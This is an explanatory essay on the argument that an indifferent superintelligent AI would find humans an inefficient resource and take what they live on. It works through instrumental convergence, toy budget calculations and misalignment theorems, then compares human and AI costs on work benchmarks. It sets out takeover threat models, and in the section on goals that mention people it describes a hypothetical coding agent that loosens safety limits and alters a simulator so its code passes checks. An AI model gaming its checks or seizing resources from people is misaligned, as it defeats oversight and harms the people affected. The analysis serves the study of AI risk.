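# Whether advanced AI systems would find humans an efficient resource

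## What the argument claims and the ideas it needs

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to people once AI systems could outdo them at nearly everything. Some expect the systems to keep humanity because people are useful for work, trade, art and discovery. Critics agree that people are useful but deny that this would protect them. They argue that for almost any goal an AI system might have, something other than a living person would serve it better or with fewer resources, so a system pursuing only that goal would use the alternative.

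Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, give this reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with versions of the hope they have come across. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed an AI that prized simplicity would come to love humans because they are so good at finding simple explanations. Other people expect an AI with aesthetic tastes to keep humans as artists. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI company xAI plans to make its systems care above all about truth and curiosity, and expects people to be safe because they produce truths and arouse curiosity.

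Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". For example, an AI that valued symmetry could make things far more symmetrical than people. They claim that whatever an AI system might use humans for, something else would do it better. They also claim that even if humans were best for some purpose, the AI would have no reason to keep the particular people who are alive now, or to leave them free and well.

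### Three ways of being a resource

In this debate, a person can be a resource in three senses: as a worker or trading partner, as raw material, and as the occupant of land and sunlight that have other uses. An old apple tree in a small garden is a resource in similar ways. It bears fruit, its trunk would make firewood, and it takes up ground and sunlight that a vegetable bed could use. Only the fruit gives the gardener a reason to keep the tree, since the firewood and the plot are reasons to cut it down.

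People who expect humans' usefulness to protect them are thinking of work and trade, but humans could also be useful as raw material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that human beings might be threats to an AI system but "certainly constitute physical resources". Humans could also occupy space that an AI system wants for something else. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats the book's comparison of this position to that of orangutans. Most people bear orangutans no ill will and would rather they thrived, but people still destroy their habitat because they want the land for other uses.

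People could be good at their work and still not be an efficient resource for an AI system. Just as a gardener might replace a productive apple tree with a younger one that bears more fruit, the system would compare what people produce with the most it could get from the same materials and space, and it may well find a better replacement.

### The terms

A woman takes a bus across town to visit a friend. The visit is her *final goal*, something she wants for its own sake. The bus ticket has only *instrumental value*, the value a thing has because it helps to reach some other goal. If the friend moves in next door, the ticket becomes worthless to her, even though the ticket itself hasn't changed. Humans' usefulness to an AI system would likewise protect them only until the system found something better.

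An *efficient means* is the option that yields the most of a goal per unit of resources spent. The bus is efficient if the traveller is short of money, and a taxi if she is short of time, so efficiency depends on the goal and on which resources are being counted. *Opportunity cost* is what someone gives up by using a resource one way instead of its best other use. If the traveller spends an afternoon with the friend instead of working, the opportunity cost is an afternoon's wages. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky applied the term to human survival. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It does not hate you, he wrote, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost.

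An *optimizer* is an agent that searches among possible actions for those that score highest by its goal. A car's route planner is a simple optimizer that compares routes and picks the quickest. If the quickest route runs down a quiet residential street, the planner sends traffic there, because it scores only travel time and gives no weight to the residents. Here, an *indifferent agent* is one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people.

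Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) define indifference formally in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states, and give the agent a utility function that scores how much it values each outcome. The total score is the sum of the scores U_i for each region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i(s) = U_i(s′) for every pair of possible states s and s′, so the region scores the same whether it contains a garden or a desert. Anything the agent does in that region is for the sake of its effects on other regions.

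A *superintelligence* is an AI system far better than the best humans at practically every mental task. Chess programs already have such a lead, but only at chess. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to answer people who think that nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence. A weak player who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still guess that it will win. But that guess relies on knowing that the program is playing to win, and nobody knows what a future AI system's final goals will be.

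*Instrumental convergence* is meant to fill that gap. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources. If one person is saving for a wedding and another for a boat, a stranger who knows neither plan can still guess that both would like more money. Besides resources, Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence and better technology. He argues that even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could build them and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really were 32. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing it cares about by checking, so an agent whose goal also included using few resources would eventually stop.

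### How the dispute began

J. Storrs Hall made an early optimistic case in "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He thought AI systems stand a very good chance of being better moral creatures than humans, and part of his argument was economic. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for all eight. Making your remaining 52 widgets and the eight doohickeys alone would have taken you eight and a half hours, and making twelve widgets would have taken Joe twelve. Hall concluded that AI systems would still benefit from trading with humans, however productive they became. He added that cheating helps only in the short run, and that an AI with an unlimited lifetime has unlimited time in which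 to be caught.

Hall acknowledged that differences in ability might be much greater among AI systems than among humans, and could cancel the evolutionary pressure to return favours. In a review, a blogger who signs himself Peter (2007) complained that Hall raised this risk and then dismissed it. Peter asked whether the Neanderthals would have fared any better if they had learned to trade with modern humans, and thought the answer was not obvious.

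In *The Basic AI Drives*, posted in November 2007 and published in 2008, Steve Omohundro argued from the nature of goal-seeking systems that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, including drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot built to play chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that such a system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

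Omohundro expects AI systems to become optimizers for a reason drawn from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending fuel and ending up no better off by its own preferences. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would try to remove such faults, and that without them it would behave as if it were maximizing a utility function. Bostrom doubts that the pressure to remove them is so general. An agent that meets nobody clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and may save itself some thinking.

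Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the argument's best-known sentence in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things out of individual molecules, and the power to rearrange the solar system unopposed. Such an AI neither hates nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

Mark Waser answered Omohundro the same year. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) restates his argument that any intelligence with enough foresight will see that ignoring everyone else works only until they turn on it together. Fox and Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that humans cannot threaten it. Waser responded that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability always wins eventually. He also conceded that a badly designed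 system could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem.

The two camps disagree less about cooperation than they seem to. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's site, lists trade among the ways AI systems would get others' resources, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect an AI system to trade for as long as trade brings in more than taking would. Hall and Waser needed trade to bring in more always, or at least in the end, but their own concessions allow for a system so far ahead of people that it would gain no more by trading than by taking.

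### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI system is a superintelligence and an optimizer: it is very good at finding the actions that serve its final goals best.
2. It can carry out those actions on its own, and people cannot stop it.
3. It is an indifferent agent: its final goals give no weight to what happens to people.
4. Such a system keeps people only if that serves its goals better than the best other use of what people consist of, occupy and consume.
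5. For almost any final goal, something else does whatever people could do for the system, and does it better or more cheaply.
6. For almost any final goal, the matter, energy and land that people depend on are worth more to the system than they cost to take.
7. So, for almost any final goal, the system would not keep people for their usefulness, and would take what they live on.

The fourth step follows from the definitions of an optimizer and an indifferent agent. The fifth and sixth are claims about engineering and efficiency, and most of the disagreement is about them. If the fifth is right and other means beat people at every job, the system has no reason to keep people for their usefulness, but it would not necessarily harm them. People have no use for most of the pebbles on a beach, and they leave them there. The argument needs the sixth step, that taking from people is worthwhile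 for the system, to conclude that people would die.

"Almost any" is the least precise phrase in the list. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there are far more scenarios in which an AI does something else than scenarios in which it builds a flourishing human civilization. That count is weak evidence on its own, because developers do not draw a system's goals at random from all possible goals. Supporting the claim requires comparing, for each goal, the use of humans with other ways of achieving it.

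The later steps all depend on the first three, any of which an AI system could fail to meet. People may still be the best means available to a less capable system. Bostrom allows that agents without advanced technology may not find extra resources worth the effort of gathering, and that rivalry between AI systems of similar power complicates the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understands. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation could be the easiest course for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

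The argument also does not cover a system that could not act on its own or did not maximize anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that designing systems that do not maximize is one of two ways to avoid the danger, and trace the idea to Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal for agents that accept any plan above a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. They are not sure it is safe, since such an agent might accept a plan to build a powerful optimizer to do the work.

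Their other way is to give the system goals that take account of people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would change the outcome, writing that an AI has to care about people "at least a little" to keep them alive and well. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, doesn't settle whether real systems will care, because it implies that both indifferent and benevolent superintelligences are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference because of how AI is trained, as AI Frontiers summarizes. Developers train a system by its outward behaviour, and what it comes to want may match that behaviour only under the conditions of training. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sugar that led them to seek energy, but they went on to invent sucralose, which provides none. This is a claim about how training works, so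 comparing the efficiency of people with that of their substitutes cannot settle it.

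## Why being useful for a goal is not being the best means to it

The argument's fifth premise is that for almost any final goal, an AI system could find something that serves the goal better than humans do or uses fewer resources. People who reject this premise usually cite something that humans do well and that the system might want. Even if they are right, this shows only that humans are useful for the goal. Humans are an efficient means only if nothing else the system could make with the same resources would serve the goal better.

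In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a smarter-than-human AI that cares about symmetry, a goal that nobody feels strongly about. People would serve this goal to some extent, since their bodies have matching left and right halves and they make many car wheels. But the atoms in a human body could form something much more symmetrical, such as a set of crystals, and a dedicated factory would make more symmetrical objects than a civilization that makes them as a sideline. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the AI would cherish people. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same mistake in *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in pods to generate power.

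This reply doesn't require guessing what a superintelligence would do. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest asking how you would get as much of a thing as possible if it were all you cared about. Anyone who thinks of one option better than humans has shown that humans are not the best, even if the system would find a still better one. The weak point is that it is easy to imagine a better source of symmetry but much harder to estimate the resources needed to build it, and efficiency depends on those resources as much as on output.

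### A budget of 1,000 units

Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of resources. Each unit it spends on people yields 0.5 of whatever it wants, and each unit it spends on machines yields 0.8. Spending everything on machines yields 800, an even split yields 250 + 400 = 650, and spending everything on people yields 500. Each unit spent on people yields 0.3 less than it would if spent on machines, so the agent spends nothing on people.

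A narrower gap would not help people. If people yielded 0.79, the agent would get 790 from people alone and 800 from machines alone, so it would still choose machines. At 0.81, it would spend the whole budget on people. When yields are constant, the agent spends everything on the best means, however close the second best is.

Yields are rarely constant, though. A farmer's second tonne of fertilizer usually adds less to the harvest than the first. Suppose the yield of machines falls steadily, from 0.8 for the first unit to 0.4 for the thousandth, while people still yield 0.5. The agent now spends 750 units on machines, at which point another unit would add only 0.5, and spends the other 250 on people. Its score is 612.5, compared with 600 for machines alone.

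Suppose an agent that spends its whole budget of 1,000 units on machines moves one small unit to people. Let H(h) be what it gets from spending h units on people, and M(m) what it gets from spending m units on machines. The agent gains H′(0), the yield of the first unit spent on people, and loses M′(1,000), the yield of the last unit spent on machines. If each additional unit spent on either one never yields more than the unit before it, the best plan includes some people exactly when H′(0) > M′(1,000). The best plan can therefore include people even if they yield less than machines on average.

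That makes the fifth premise harder to defend than it appears from the simple sum, but the rule covers every other use of the resources, including uses not yet invented. If another kind of machine always yields 0.55 per unit, the agent spends 625 units on the original machine and 375 on the new one, scores about 628, and again spends nothing on people. People also need some resources just to stay alive. If the first 100 units spent on them do only that, the 250 units in the earlier example yield 75 instead of 125, and the total falls to 562.5, less than machines alone would give.

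An agent might also value variety for its own sake. Suppose it measures success by adding up the square roots of each source's output. A little output from a new source then always adds more than the same amount from one already in use, so every source gets something. Each source's share of the budget is its yield divided by the sum of all the yields. If people yield 0.5 and one kind of machine yields 0.8, people get 0.5/1.3 of the budget, or 385 units. With ten such kinds of machine, people get 59 units, and with a thousand they get about 0.6, which may be too little to keep anyone alive.

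Some people expect AI systems to value human advice because a range of perspectives is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI minds that are far more diverse than humans and need fewer resources to run. On the square-root calculation, their reply works if there are many such kinds and each is about as useful as people. A defender of human diversity could answer that minds from a single designer may share its blind spots, and that people, who came about differently, might notice mistakes those minds all miss. In that case the first few human advisers could be very valuable, but the agent would still have little reason to keep eight billion of them.

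### Which people, and in what condition

Yudkowsky and Soares go on to suppose that the AI has a peculiar notion of symmetry by which humans are outstanding. Even then, the people now alive would not necessarily do well. For their usefulness alone to keep them alive, free and healthy, three comparisons have to come out in their favour:

1. Humans have to serve the goal better than anything non-human.
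2. The people now alive have to serve it better than people whom the AI could clone or breed.
3. Free and healthy people have to serve it better than confined ones.

The symmetry-loving AI could clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer more symmetrical people, and then store them wherever space took the fewest resources, much as egg producers do with hens. Confinement can increase total output even if it makes each person less productive. Suppose a free person takes ten units of resources to keep and produces five units of output, while a confined person takes four and produces three. With 1,000 units of resources, the AI could keep 100 free people, who produce 500 units, or 250 confined people, who produce 750.

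The present population's one advantage over its possible replacements is that it already exists. Raising a new generation takes decades, so an agent in a hurry might prefer the people it has. That would protect them for about a lifetime, or less if the agent had a quicker way to make people.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a good outcome would need too many pleasant coincidences. But the comparisons are not independent, so multiplying three small probabilities would make a good outcome look less likely than it is. If an AI wanted paintings, and people painted well only when they were free and healthy, then any goal that favoured human painters would also favour free ones. The AI would still have no reason to grant a freedom that did not improve the paintings.

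### Schmidhuber on simplicity

Schmidhuber's proposal starts from a theory of curiosity. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that data becomes "temporarily interesting" to an observer who learns to compress it better, that is, to describe it in fewer bits. He measures the subjective beauty of some data by how few bits the observer needs to encode it. Interest is the change in beauty from one moment to the next:

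I(t) = B(t) − B(t−1)

Here B(t) is the negative of the number of bits needed at time t. If a listener needs 1,000 bits to encode a melody, then notices a repeated theme and needs only 600, the melody had an interest of 400. Once the listener has nothing more to notice, interest falls to zero and the melody becomes boring.

He thought machines with this drive would take an interest in people, which he attributed to "artificial curiosity" in the interview *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he wanted developers to give superintelligent AI one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything it has seen. Such a system would have some taste for science and art, which humans produce.

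Yudkowsky raised his objection with Schmidhuber in person after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. An AI with that goal could build devices that turn a short secret "seed" into a stream of random-looking data and then reveal the seed. Suppose the stream is a million bits long and the seed is 256 bits. Before the reveal, the AI needs about a million bits to encode what it has seen. Afterwards it needs only the seed and a short program, so its description shrinks by nearly a million bits. It can then run the next device. Yudkowsky and Soares reckon that such a scheme could satisfy the goal thousands or millions of times faster than conversations with people could.

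The AI can surprise itself with a device it built if the device picks its seed at random and keeps it hidden. The AI then knows the design but still cannot predict the output. Schmidhuber could amend his formula to exclude such devices, but he would then have to find and exclude whatever scored best under the new formula.

By his own definition, interest is also poor protection. A curious machine would stay interested in people only while it was still getting better at predicting them, and only if it improved faster by studying them than by studying anything else that took the same effort. Interest doesn't imply kindness either, since a beetle collector can be fascinated by beetles and still pin them to a board.

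When the consulting firm BCG asked Schmidhuber whether people should fear smarter AIs, he gave a different reason for calm, saying that "most beings are mostly interested in those who are similar to themselves". An AI system probably has more in common with other AI systems than with people, so by this reasoning it would mostly ignore people, which is hard to reconcile with being very interested in them. But he wrote in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly "seem doomed", because users will give them many different goals, often in conflict with human ones.

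Yudkowsky and Soares think proposals like his come from considering only the solutions that a person would enjoy. They compare them to a past mistake in biology. Early in the twentieth century, biologists wondered why foxes had not evolved to eat fewer rabbits, which would have spared the fox population its regular famines. In the late 1970s, Michael J. Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that rewarded populations for limiting their own growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, but none ate less. Natural selection is not an agent with a plan, so the experiment is only an analogy, but it shows that a solution can be very different from the one people hoped for.

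### Musk on truth and curiosity

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and explained its approach to safety that July. Fortune (2023) reported his view that an AI that is as curious and truthful as possible would probably be the safest, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a similar remark by Musk that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

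Both remarks compare humanity with bare rock. A curious superintelligence would also compare it with everything else it could do with the Earth, including making things that do not exist yet. Being more interesting than bare rock would not give the superintelligence a reason to keep humanity if one of those alternatives interested it more.

In a 2026 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk said that an AI curious about the universe would want to understand "where will humanity go". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Musk also thought that robots would be less interesting than people because they would all be the same. Mowshowitz asked why an AI that minded this would not make the robots different.

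A better defence of Musk's view would start from the fact that human history has happened only once. An AI that destroyed humanity before studying it would lose a source of information it might never be able to recreate, and its own simulations might teach it little it did not already know. This gives a curious agent a good reason to wait, but a weaker reason to keep everyone alive indefinitely, because it could make detailed records, keep a small sample of people, or learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone.

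The plan has continued under SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which acquired xAI in February 2026. According to a May headline in DoNews' *xAI*, a page of Chinese technology news, Musk was dissolving xAI as a separate company and renaming it SpaceXAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public, still describes the AI model Grok as "designed as a truth-seeking AI model". SpaceX uses "truth seeking" to mean a constant effort to establish the facts from evidence and logic, and the filing's summary presents this as the way to understand the universe and as a commercial advantage.

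Musk does not now rely on curiosity alone. In the podcast he said that he would tell Grok to expand human consciousness. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he told employees in August that SpaceX would train Grok on internal company data to instil human-aligned values, and that they should think of themselves as its parents. In both cases he is trying to make the system care about people directly, so the efficiency argument does not count against these attempts. Whether training on a company's internal data can instil such care is a separate question.

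### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the budget calculation. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J < L. All the attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state of the world s, where C rises whenever any attribute rises.

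They show that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in its goal, and get a higher score, so this would not be the final state.

This does no harm if the minimum is tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the person is sure to lose. Roughly, this happens when any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. For any outcome, however bad, there is then a minimum low enough that the robot eventually produces a worse one.

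Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four quantities are 5. If the system continues, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

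The theorem describes what an indifferent agent does to things outside its goal, but it doesn't show whether people are useful. In the model, C rises with every attribute, so more human well-being always leaves less for everything else. That assumption would be false if healthy people produced more than they consumed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume something close to the fifth premise.

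They also prove that the person can gain if the robot holds the attributes missing from its goal at their starting values, or if the person keeps updating that goal. Updating works only when the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its goal. The efficiency argument's second premise, that people cannot stop the system, rules out updating.

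Later work covers goals that a system learns from human choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely. They consider goals that score only outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. That threshold is no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of the world would achieve, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is higher than what a capable agent typically achieves for people while pursuing an unrelated goal. They prove that

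bits needed ≥ D / p

where p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. D measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. With a threshold of 0.5, a result of 0.001 and a p of one in a million, D is about 4 and the minimum is about four million bits. That is only half a megabyte, so the theorem alone does not make a safe goal impractical. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases are far worse, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of them.

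They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but people's preferences are more regular than even this allows, and a system could learn a lot from the regularities. More encouragingly, they also prove that with the right limit on its capabilities, an agent with a poor goal can do better for people than an agent with no knowledge, so the danger comes from great competence.

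### Goals that mention people

A goal can refer to people, in which case nothing non-human can substitute for them. An AI that wants human approval, for example, needs humans to give it. But people as they are now, living as they do now, might not be the most efficient source of approval. The AI might get it more efficiently from people bred to be easily pleased, or from sedated people with a button in reach. Mowshowitz makes the same point about an AI that finds humans interesting, and doubts that people would enjoy their lives if it reshaped humanity to be as interesting to it as possible.

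Even the comparison with non-humans depends on how developers define approval. If the goal is a high number in a record of ratings, the system can write the number itself. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an energy company rewards a coding agent for keeping power cuts rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

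Human welfare is a better goal, because sedated and confined people score badly if the system correctly measures how well people's lives go. The present population could still lose out, because a system that adds up welfare regardless of whose it is might get more from new people who need less space or are easier to make happy. To protect people now alive, the goal has to give weight to them in particular.

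An agent with that goal would not be indifferent to people, so the third premise does not apply to it. Goals that give the right kind of weight to people are therefore exceptions to "almost any", and these are the goals many developers are trying to instil.

### Agents that do not look for the best option

Some agents would settle for an option that is good enough. With the original yields of 0.5 and 0.8, an agent that uses h of its 1,000 units on people scores 800 − 0.3h. If it accepts any plan that scores at least 600, it could use up to 666 units on people, but it would be equally satisfied to use none. Its choice may depend on which plan it considers first. An agent that starts from the world as it is and makes small changes might well leave people in place, whereas one that designs its plan from scratch has no reason to include them. This assumes that the agent remains satisfied with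 good enough, which is disputed.

Other agents might want the best option but have to give up too much to look for it. Suppose an agent spends its whole budget of 1,000 units on people and gets 500 in return. It thinks a research project has a one in ten chance of finding machines that return 0.8 per unit. Success would add 300, so the project is worth 30 on average. If running the project means giving up 40 in returns, the agent does better to keep the people and not look.

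This protection weakens as the agent's resources grow. With a million units, the same project is worth 30,000 on average but may take hardly any more units to carry out, because a design has to be found only once. The difficulty of the search is therefore a good reason to expect that small or slow-witted agents would keep using people, but not that a superintelligence with a planet's resources would. People are also already doing much of the searching, since companies spend heavily on machines that can replace paid workers.

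## Thinking work: people compared with AI systems

Companies can now buy many kinds of mental work from either people or AI systems. Comparing their prices, times and error rates partly tests the fifth premise, that for anything people do, something else does it better or more cheaply. Where an AI system already does a job as well as people for less money, people are no longer the efficient way to do it. People still do some jobs better, but they may not keep that lead, because the AI systems now on sale are not superintelligences.

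### Price and time on professional tasks

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wide range of office work, with 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations who had 14 years' experience on average. One task is to draw up a stage plan for a touring band, showing where each musician stands and which microphones and monitors they need. Experts in the same occupation compare an AI model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which is which.

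On a subset of 220 tasks, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, which works out at about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. But its work won only 39% of the comparisons, so somebody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what it would cost to let the model try once, have an expert review the result, and have the expert do the task by hand if the result was not good enough:

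expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected cost is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the price of the model's attempt, R is the price of the review, H is the price of an expert doing the whole task, and w is the share of attempts that are good enough. A review took 109 minutes on average, worth $86. For GPT-5, the expected cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Using the expert alone costs only 1.18 times as much.

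Experts reject the work of newer models less often. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham) reported 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and that April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and these charges have become a small part of the total cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million tokens it writes and $0.40 per million it rereads from a stored copy. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and reread five million would cost $10. At that price and a success rate of 84.9%, the expected cost of a GDPval task falls to about $151, of which $86 is for review. If an expert still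 checked everything, even a free model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than having the expert do the task.

Whether a review is worth $86 depends on what it prevents. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing answers, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, so roughly 1.8% of all its answers were that bad. If reviewers caught every one, and reviews had no other benefit, they would pay for themselves when a catastrophic answer cost more than about $4,700. This threshold rises as models improve, so fewer tasks justify paying a person to check them. For a model that lost 15.1% of the time, with the same 3% of its losses catastrophic, the threshold would be about $19,000.

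According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the test with AI judges. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points. The current scale instead sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. By the usual formula for such ratings, Claude would win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model. These scores compare AI models with one another and give little indication of how far the best ones are ahead of people.

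The cost of a given level of performance has also been falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scores about as well as GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general index at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

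### Work that the tests leave out

Most jobs are messier than a GDPval task. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with the information needed to do it, and the model answers once, without the back-and-forth between a worker and a client. They therefore expect high scores to mean that people keep their jobs but delegate more work to models and spend more of their time checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues found some support for this when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

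The results on longer or messier work are mixed. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as animating a product or arranging a song, that took people 29 hours on average. In February 2026 the best AI system completed 4% of them to a professional standard. On APEX-Agents, where models do legal, banking or consulting work using a cluttered set of files, the best score in February was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a top score of 75.5%, but Mercor has revised the test since February.

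Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) limited *GDPx* to fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity. The best model scored 12% at the start of November 2026. A low score shows that the tasks are hard for AI, but it shows that people are the better choice only if experts with the same time or money would do better. Price can also favour people on easier work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, although a cheaper model may be good enough for those.

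Experienced employees have an advantage today because they know their office, its customers and its unwritten rules. But an AI system could acquire much of this knowledge by working there for the same length of time. Employees also know what the customer or the boss wants. An AI system needs to know this to serve people, but an agent indifferent to people and pursuing its own goal would need to know it only when it had to deal with them.

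### The energy used in a seven-hour task

The expert's $361 is mostly a wage, which can fall much further than the energy needed to keep a person alive. That energy is therefore a better guide to the resources a system would need to support people it didn't pay. The energy a person uses for a GDPval task of about seven hours depends on what one counts.

A human brain runs on about 20 W, so it uses 0.14 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in seven hours. The whole body runs on about 100 W and uses 0.7 kWh in the same time. People in rich countries also use energy to heat homes, drive cars and make the goods they buy. BLOG@CACM's *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models* puts total energy use in the United States at close to 80,000 kWh per person per year. That is an average of 9,100 W, or 64 kWh in seven hours.

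Estimates for AI agents are rough because companies seldom publish how much energy a whole task uses. One range for a GDPval-style task is 0.05 to 0.5 kWh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for one query to a large model in an efficient data centre, and more than ten times as much for long reasoning or agentic queries. The range corresponds to about 160 to 1,600 ordinary queries, or fewer than a tenth as many long ones. That is plausible for an agent that works through files, writes a document and corrects it.

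On these figures, an agent uses from about a third of the brain's energy to about three and a half times as much. It uses less than the whole body, and at most a hundredth of an American's share of national energy use. Failed attempts raise the energy used per success. At GPT-5's success rate of 39%, each success takes about 2.6 attempts, so the top of the agent's range rises to 1.3 kWh, above the body's 0.7 kWh. At a success rate of 84.9%, the top of the range is about 0.6 kWh.

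Oviedo and colleagues think that better models, software and chips could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. Even the top of the energy range would then fall to 63 Wh or less, under half of what the brain uses. But companies might use some of the saving for longer reasoning.

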